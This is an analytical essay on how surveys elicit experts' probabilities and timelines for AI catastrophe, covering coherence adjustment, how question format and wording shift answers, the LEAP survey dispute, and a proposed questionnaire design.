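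Averaging estimates of extinction also can't cancel out their errors. Extinction will either happen or not, so estimates between 0% and 100% will all be too low or all be too high. If two people say 5% and 25% and humanity survives, their errors are 5 and 25 points. Their average estimate of 15% is off by 15 points, which is the same as their average error. Averaging still helps if large errors count for more, as they do when errors are squared. The squared error of the average estimate is 225, while the two people's squared errors average 325.

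Averaging the answers to two forms of a question removes the bias only if the two forms have equal and opposite biases. If researchers' real beliefs match the answers in years (17 years), the midpoint of 25.5 years is 8.5 years too late, and if they match the answers in probabilities (34 years), it is 8.5 years too early. If both forms lead researchers to give dates for HLMI that are too early, for example because both encourage them to assume it will come, the midpoint is also too early.

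The published combined figure is 24 years. It would have been 25.5 if the team had averaged dates instead of probabilities. Averaging the two constant-hazard curves gives almost the same result as the published figure, 23.6 years. Those curves would give 20 years if the answers in years had three quarters of the weight, and 28 if the answers in probabilities did. Equal weighting is sensible when it is unclear which form of question is better, though it is not evidence that the true figure lies in the middle. Keeping the weights fixed also makes survey waves easier to compare.

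### Adjusting and weighting incoherent answers

If each person answers several linked questions, an analyst can use the rules of probability to correct the answers. Suppose someone gives an 8% chance that AI causes extinction through loss of control, 4% that it does so in some other way, and 6% that it does so at all. The first two should add up to the third. The standard method finds the coherent set of numbers with the smallest sum of squared differences from the originals. Here, those numbers are 6%, 2% and 8%.

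This adjustment always reduces the total squared error across the three answers, because every possible outcome is coherent. The reduction can be small, though. If AI never causes extinction, the total falls from 116 to 104, and the overall estimate gets worse because it has risen from 6% to 8%. The method spreads the inconsistency across the answers without identifying which one was wrong.

An analyst can also give less weight to people whose answers needed more correction. One common formula is

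weight = exp(−β × distance),

where the distance is the square root of the summed squared changes and β sets how harsh the penalty is. In the example the distance is 0.035. With β at 10, this person would count for about 71% as much as someone whose answers were perfectly coherent.

Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, tested coherence weighting on two sets of earlier experiments. In one, 58 students judged whether factual statements were true. In the other, 2,858 people worked out probabilities from statistics about imaginary turtles. Coherence weighting reduced the average error by up to 21.4% in the first set and 38.0% in the second, compared with equal weights. These were the best results among many combinations of formula, penalty and group size. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* reports that adjustment and weighting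 together improved on a simple average by up to 30%.

Adjustment seems more dependable than weighting. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* found that adjustment always made answers more accurate, while the benefit of weighting varied and was smaller on questions unrelated to those used to set the weights. In an experiment with 50 British intelligence analysts, the probabilities they gave to four competing possibilities added up to more than 150% on average. Adjustment cut their average error by 35%, and averaging all 50 sets of adjusted answers cut it by 61%. Weighting by coherence did slightly worse than equal weights. *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) also found large gains from adjusting and averaging, but two structured methods of analysis did not improve accuracy.

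Collins and colleagues suggest two reasons why weighting can work. Some tasks, like the turtle problem, require people to apply the rules of probability, so coherent people get the right answer. In other tasks, coherence helps identify people who know the facts. Someone who knows that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon will give consistent answers about him and Buzz Aldrin without thinking about probability. Weighting worked better on the factual questions when the related statements were far apart, because the separation made it harder for people who were guessing to stay consistent.

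Neither reason applies well to AI catastrophe. Nobody knows the answer, and a person can be coherent at 0.1% or at 70%. In the turtle experiments, four people answered 50% to everything. Their answers were coherent but useless, and they made the heavily weighted averages of large groups less accurate. The equivalent for extinction is someone who answers 0% to every question.

The usual distance measure also favours low estimates. A sceptic might answer 0.1% to all three linked questions, while a worried expert answers 30%, 20% and 35%. The sceptic's first two answers add up to twice the third, which is a larger relative inconsistency than the expert's 50% against 35%. But the sceptic's distance is 0.0006 and the expert's is 0.087, so with β at 10 the sceptic would get more than twice the expert's weight. Weighting by coherence could therefore lower a group's estimate of catastrophe just because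 small probabilities can't be far apart in absolute terms.

### What adjustment would do to ESPAI

Most ESPAI respondents answered the long-run question and one extinction question, so an analyst could adjust each person's answers separately. Suppose someone gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years and a 20% chance of being extremely bad if it exists. If "extremely bad" means the same as catastrophe in the general question, their answer to the general question should be at least 10%, and an answer of 5% would need adjusting. But if the person counted more outcomes as "extremely bad" than as catastrophe, the answers might be coherent, and adjusting them would introduce an error.

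The mean estimates for the general question (16.2%) and for loss of control (19.4%) are incoherent with each other. Because they come from different people, an analyst would have to adjust them for the whole group. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* describes a method that finds the coherent forecasts closest to all those a panel has given. If every answer counts equally, the closest coherent estimate here is 17.3% for both questions.

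That solution obeys the rules of probability but is hard to believe, because it leaves no chance that AI causes extinction without a loss of control. Few of the respondents can have meant that, so the adjustment makes their estimates consistent without recovering what they believed.

### ESPAI researchers and AI safety leaders

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed the people who planned to attend. The summit is a small meeting for people who lead work on AI safety and on other threats to humanity's survival. Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers publicly. Their median estimate of the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and the middle half lay between 14% and 50%.

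The most similar ESPAI question, about catastrophe from AI within 100 years, had a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. With 59 respondents, the standard error of the summit mean is about three points, so chance can't explain a gap of nearly 20 points, though the difference in wording could explain some of it.

The time limit can't explain why the estimate for 2100 is higher, because a shorter period should lower the estimate. The period from early 2026 to 2100 is about 26 years shorter than the 100 years in ESPAI's question. At a constant hazard, ESPAI's median of 5% within 100 years would become about 3.7% within 74.

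A more important difference is that the summit question did not mention AI, so it also covered nuclear war, pandemics and other causes. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 5%, like the median ESPAI respondent, would have to put the risk from other causes at 21% to reach 25% overall. That seems high, especially for a group so concerned about AI, but other causes may well add a few percentage points.

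The summit question may also cover milder outcomes. ESPAI asked about disempowerment "similarly permanent and severe" to extinction, while the summit survey asked only whether it was permanent. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence. These differences in interpretation could make individual answers much higher or lower.

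ESPAI shows roughly how much wording can change estimates among similar people. Its four questions about extremely bad outcomes had means between 9% and 19.4%, so even the highest is about 15 points below the summit mean. However, all four kept AI as the cause, so the summit's wording could have shifted estimates by more than this range.

Differences between the respondents probably account for most of the gap. The organisers acknowledge that their sample probably leans towards people who already think these risks deserve special attention. ESPAI chose researchers by their publications, not by their interest in risk. The surveys were also two years apart, and rapid AI progress in that time may have raised estimates in both groups. Since neither group answered the other's question, we can't divide the gap exactly between wording, time and people.

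Comparing their timelines is even harder. The summit attendees gave years, and their median was 2033 for a 50% chance of AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. ESPAI's date of 2047 for HLMI combines both forms of the question, so the gap between the two dates would reflect the question's form as well as a difference of opinion. The ESPAI researchers who, like the attendees, gave years had a raw median of 2043 for HLMI and 2093 for all occupations. The summit's definition is worded like the occupations question but leaves out the hardest tenth of jobs, so the real difference could be from about ten years to several decades.

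Pooling the two surveys' estimates of catastrophe would hide these differences. If every person counted equally, ESPAI's 655 answers to the 100-year question would far outweigh the summit's 59, and the combined mean would be 16%. If each survey counted equally, it would be 24%. The choice would depend on whose judgement the analyst trusted, and neither figure would answer the question that either group was asked.

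## Designing questions that resist the effect of direction

A survey team can measure the effect of direction, reduce it in each respondent's answers, and report what is left. These aims can conflict. For example, software that rejects incoherent answers makes the results look better but discards the answers respondents first wanted to give, which the team needs to measure the effect.

### Measuring the effect with random groups

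The random assignment of ESPAI's two timing forms is a good model for measurement. Its main cost is the number of respondents it takes. Answers to ESPAI's general question about catastrophe had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d points between two groups' means, at the usual 5% significance level, a team needs about

n = 15.7 × (23 ÷ d)²

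people in each group. A 10-point difference takes about 83 people per group. A 3-point difference, roughly the gap between ESPAI's general and control questions, takes about 920, so a panel of a few hundred experts would usually miss it. Whatever the size of the survey, the team should publish each group's results before combining them. Someone who sees only ESPAI's combined date of 2047 for HLMI can't tell that the two forms gave dates 17 years apart.

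A study needs fewer respondents if it asks each person in both forms, because differences of opinion between people no longer add noise to the comparison. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, used this design with 1,147 people recruited online. The questions were about general quantities, such as the dollar's closing value against the rouble on a certain day. In one format, people divided 100% among fixed ranges of values. In the other, they gave the value they thought the outcome had a 5% chance of not exceeding, and did the same for 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%. Everyone answered two sets of questions in the first forecasting survey and again in the last, with the formats reversed.

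### Asking one person in both directions

A team can also ask each respondent both forms of the question in the same survey and let the respondent resolve any conflict. Suppose a researcher gives 2050 as the year by which HLMI has a 50% chance of existing, then several questions later gives HLMI a 30% chance of existing by 2066. The survey then shows her both answers and explains that the first implies at least a 50% chance by 2066, while the second puts her 50% year after 2066. She can change either answer or both, or say that she can't decide.

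The team should randomise which form comes first and keep the original answers. People's first answers, given before they see the other form, allow the same comparison between groups as in ESPAI. Their final answers show whether reconciliation worked. If people who started with years end at a median of 2050 and people who started with probabilities end at 2058, eight years of the effect remain, and the team should report them.

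Reconciliation can fail without anyone noticing. A respondent who remembers her first answer may calculate the second from it, so she looks coherent but has thought about the question only once. Putting other questions between the two makes this harder. She may also choose a number between her two answers just to get past the screen, which has the same weakness as averaging the two forms. A text box asking why she changed her answer would help to show whether she reconsidered or just compromised, though it takes more of her time.

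Software can run the same kind of check on other linked answers. When ESPAI respondents gave probabilities that fell as the dates got later, the survey software could have prompted them to clarify. Zhu and colleagues found similar mistakes in the other format, where some people entered values that fell, or that rose and then fell. In a reply to Morris (2023), *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, Stan Pinsent suggested also showing people less obvious implications of their answers. For example, someone who puts the risk from all biological causes at 1% and from natural pandemics at 0.8% would learn that these figures make natural pandemics 80% of the biological risk, and could then change either number.

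Researchers have automated consistency checks for AI forecasters, which can answer far more questions than a person would be willing to. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Daniel Paleka and colleagues built a system that writes sets of logically related questions, collects the answers and calculates how much a trader could earn by betting against them. More consistent models tended to be more accurate on questions with known outcomes. This only weakly supports using coherence to judge estimates of extinction, for the same reasons that coherence weighting is poorly suited to them. The checks are more useful for catching mistakes while the respondent can still correct them.

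### Covering the whole range of outcomes

People who name a range tend to make it too narrow, but less so when they judge ranges that somebody else has proposed. In *A Simple Remedy for Overprecision in Judgment*, Uriel Haran, Don Moore and Carey Morewedge (2010) extended this approach by dividing the entire range of possible answers into intervals and asking participants to give each interval a probability. In three experiments, this significantly reduced overconfidence compared with asking directly for a 90% range. Participants who had used the method were also better calibrated when they later gave ordinary ranges.

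The experiment by Zhu and colleagues favours the opposite format, but on a different measure, namely how consistently each format identifies the same people as good forecasters. The correlation between a person's accuracy in the first and last forecasting surveys was 0.58 when people gave values for fixed probabilities, and 0.26 when they divided 100% among fixed ranges. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, since each format had its own accuracy score, and in simulations the scores for fixed ranges bunched together when outcomes were unsurprising. A consistent format can also be biased, since someone whose dates are always 20 years too early is still consistent.

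Covering the whole range can inflate estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe. Suppose a survey offers three periods up to 2100, "after 2100" and "never", and a respondent is 95% sure that AI will never cause a catastrophe. If her answer gives 90% of the weight to that belief and 10% to an even split across the five options, she will put only 87.5% on "never" (0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20%). The layout has raised her estimate of the risk from 5% to 12.5%. It is safer to ask first whether a catastrophe will ever happen, and then to ask when, assuming it does.

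Researchers could avoid listing any dates or probabilities. *Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions* (Eyting and Schmidt, 2019) asks people for several predictions of the same number and pays them under a rule that makes their answers reveal part of their probability distribution. This prevents anchoring on listed numbers, but it depends on paying people according to what happens, and nobody who correctly predicted extinction could be paid.

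### Explaining both catastrophe and survival

Backward exercises should be paired with forward ones, because explaining an extinction probably raises people's estimates of it. Teams that hold a premortem find more good reasons for a failure, but a survey also needs an unbiased number. One solution is to ask respondents for an estimate, then have them explain, in random order, how the catastrophe happened and how humanity avoided it, and then ask for a revised estimate.

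*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes a similar pair of prompts for AI forecasters. One is "What chain of events and factors led to this outcome?" and the other is about what prevented it. In a survey of people, both explanations should be equally long, because struggling to think of many reasons can make an outcome seem less likely. The published results have to include the first estimate, because the exercise may improve a respondent's thinking but also changes the opinion that the survey was meant to record.

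### When percentages become odds

A survey could remove every effect of direction and still get answers that depend heavily on the format. For example, in the companion survey to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates about the same risks as the tournament's participants. It later asked members of the same sample again in a different format.

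| Risk by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds, beside examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The first estimate fell by a factor of 750,000 and the second by 600,000, far more than any effect of direction on estimates of AI risk. With 8 billion people alive, a 2% risk of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, while a risk of 1 in 30 million amounts to about 270.

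At least three things changed at once. People first gave a percentage, then filled in the X in "1 in X". The second time, they saw ten examples, including a coin flip (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Being asked again may also have made them think something was wrong with their first answer.

In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, describes a further test without the lowest examples. Several people then chose the lowest probability still on the list. They may have been badly calibrated or using the bottom of the list to mean that the risk was very small. Either way, the examples clearly affect people's answers, and the median of 1 in 15 million is no more trustworthy than the 5%. The percentage scale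 probably also misleads people. Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about AI causing extinction and put the chance at about 15%.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* proposed a way to separate the causes. Some respondents would see the same rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning. Others would answer in odds but see more common events, such as rolling a five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). If odds alone lower the estimates, the second group should still give very small numbers.

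We don't know how experts would respond to the odds format. In September 2024, Karger said the institute had not yet tried it with experts or superforecasters, and no later test on them seems to have been published. An institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in the tournament, since most of its experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But a smaller effect could still be very large. If the format cut the experts' 3% for AI extinction by a factor of 10,000 and the superforecasters' 0.38% by a factor of 1,000, both groups would end up at around 1 in 300,000, and most of the disagreement between them would disappear.

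Karger proposes finding out which format works best on rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from bee stings, and then using that format to ask about extinction. In an experiment led by Pavel Atanasov, early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produce more accurate answers. Morris describes a related plan to ask whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning. These tests can show whether people know how to express a small probability, but not whether the probability of extinction is small, which is what AI researchers disagree about.

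### The question LEAP panelists answered

A team that designs a question carefully can still report the answer to a different one. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. According to Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, the question was "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. In its report, the institute treated the average predicted percentages as probabilities, and said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one.

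In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, the blogger titotal distinguishes three questions that the institute had treated as one. The table adapts titotal's examples to show how one person could answer all three consistently.

| Question | Answer | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 23% | None |
| How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice? | 36% | The panel has a 90% chance of choosing it if progress is rapid, and 20% if not |
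| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? | 35% | An 85% share if progress is rapid, and 20% if not |

The last answer averages the two possible futures (0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%), which is the best answer under the scoring rule that LEAP used. Someone who gave the single most likely share would answer 20%. We therefore can't convert the panelists' answers back into probabilities of rapid progress without knowing what each of them expected of the others. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, also admitted to misreading the question, and others may have too.

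The institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It also defended the design, because people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid and a vote gives it something to score. Some questions don't need a vote. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. An accepted proof by AI would settle that question.

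Karger also argued that asking panelists how the panel will vote is useful when an individual is stubborn, because someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still predict fairly what colleagues will say. titotal replied that one number can't separate a person's view of AI from their view of the panel. A panelist who expects half the votes to go to "rapid" may think rapid progress is 50% likely, or may think the panel will vote at random.

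The institute's own researchers had earlier proposed a design that avoids this. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends asking forecasters for their own estimate of a distant event and, separately, for their prediction of another team's median estimate. Researchers can score the prediction within days and still have the forecasters' own estimates. LEAP's scenario question asked only about other people, and titotal recommends putting the direct question back.

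The correction left a second dispute unresolved. Bouchard objected that the slow scenario was too ambitious to be the lowest option. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Someone who expected almost no progress had no lower option to choose, and seeing this scenario labelled "slow" may have made faster progress seem normal. One of the report's authors replied that the wording "best matching" covers slower futures too, that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived, and that more options would have lengthened an already long question.

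Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a grant to the institute, argued that the answers show little sign of bias because panelists gave the slow scenario only 28%. Bouchard replied convincingly that the figure would also be low if the label had pushed people towards the faster scenarios, so answers to one version of a question can't show whether it is biased. As of December 2026, AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the slow scenario turned out not to be an ambitious floor for software, but this doesn't show whether it influenced the answers in 2025. The institute could have tested that by giving a random half of the panel a fourth option with little or no progress, and it has said that it is testing such effects within LEAP.

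### What researchers mention unprompted

An open question lists no years, probabilities or scenarios. In June and July 2024, a team at University College London surveyed AI researchers and received 4,260 usable responses. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers to "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who wrote something, 3.4% mentioned existential risk, 4.0% alignment and control, and 1.0% disempowerment. These are the three worries closest to AI catastrophe, and at most 8.4% of those people raised any of them, since the team sorted the answers by hand and could put one answer in up to three categories. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%).

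These figures measure what comes to mind first, and are compatible with ESPAI's median estimate of 5%. A researcher can think that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. Asking for "one thing" also leaves out respondents' other worries, and "malicious use" could include somebody using AI to design a pandemic.

Karanam answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". The survey can't support this, because it had no question about whether researchers were concerned about extinction, only one about whether it was their greatest worry. Elsewhere, Karanam is more careful and values the answers as a record of how researchers now perceive risk, not as predictions.

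O'Donovan and colleagues criticise ESPAI for asking researchers to put a probability on extinction, which they think conceals the diversity and uncertainty of opinion. Their results are a good reason to add an open question to a survey about AI catastrophe, and to put it first, because once the survey has mentioned extinction, nobody can tell which respondents would have thought of it themselves. The drawback is that someone has to sort thousands of answers by hand and judge where each one belongs.

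### A questionnaire on AI catastrophe

The following questionnaire combines these methods and is designed for about 2,778 respondents, the number ESPAI had in 2023. A randomly chosen 70% give their probabilities as percentages, without examples. The other 30% are split equally into three groups, which use percentages with examples, odds without examples, and odds with examples. The main group has about 1,945 people, enough to detect a 3-point difference between its two halves. Each smaller group has about 278, which is plenty to detect an effect as large as the one found among the public.

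1. "Which possible effects of AI this century worry you most? Name up to three." This comes before any mention of catastrophe, and allowing three answers reveals worries that a single answer would hide.

2. "How likely is it that AI ever causes human extinction, or leaves humanity permanently without control over its future? Include accidents and deliberate misuse. How much of this probability is for extinction?" The first number gives the level at which the respondent's curve flattens out. The second prevents the team from mistaking different definitions of catastrophe for different opinions about AI.

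3. "How likely is it that this will have happened by the end of 2035, 2050 and 2100?" This is the fixed-year question. Half of the respondents answer it here and half answer question 5 here.

4. "How likely is it that no major government sets binding limits on the development of more capable AI by the end of 2030? If you learned that none had, how likely would a catastrophe be? What if you learned that one had?" These answers should combine to give the answer to question 2. The word "learned" tells people to treat the condition as evidence and not as a policy they are imposing. Asking for both cases makes it less likely that someone will take the first as a hint.

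5. "Suppose AI does cause such a catastrophe. By what year is there a 25%, 50% and 75% chance that it has already happened?" With ESPAI's fixed probabilities, many researchers would have to answer "never". The condition lets someone with a total of 2% give meaningful dates. Multiplying by the answer to question 2 makes them comparable with the answers to question 3.

6. "Here is what your answers imply about one another. Would you like to change any of them?" The screen ignores gaps small enough to come from rounding, and respondents may leave a conflict in place. The team keeps both versions.

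7. "Describe one way AI could cause this catastrophe and one way humanity could avoid it. Would you now change your answer to question 2?" The order of the two explanations is random, so the team can see whether the last one explained pulls the estimate towards it.

8. "What do you think the median first answer to question 2 will be in this survey?" The team can score this at once, and because it comes after the respondent's own estimate, nobody has to guess one from the other. It should not decide whose estimates count for more. In the tournament, the people who best predicted others' views gave lower estimates of risk, but someone who assumes that everyone agrees with them will predict well whenever they hold the common view.

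The questionnaire does not ask for short-term forecasts as a way to choose between groups of experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared answers to 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both had underestimated AI progress, so there was little reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction based on their records.

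Suppose a respondent puts the total risk at 8% in question 2, and gives 1%, 2% and 3% for the three dates in question 3. In question 4, she thinks there is a 50% chance of no binding limits, with a 12% risk in that case and 2% otherwise. These combine to 7%, close enough to 8%. In question 5, she gives the years 2045, 2060 and 2090. Three quarters of 8% is 6%, so her answers imply a 6% risk by 2090, but in question 3 she gave only 3% by 2100.

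When the screen shows her this, she realises that she had pictured only the fastest routes to catastrophe when she gave the years. She raises her estimate for 2100 from 3% to 5% and moves her last two dates. Her years now imply a 4% risk by 2080 and 6% by 2150, which is consistent with her new estimate. The published data would include both her original and revised estimates, labelled with the form she saw first.
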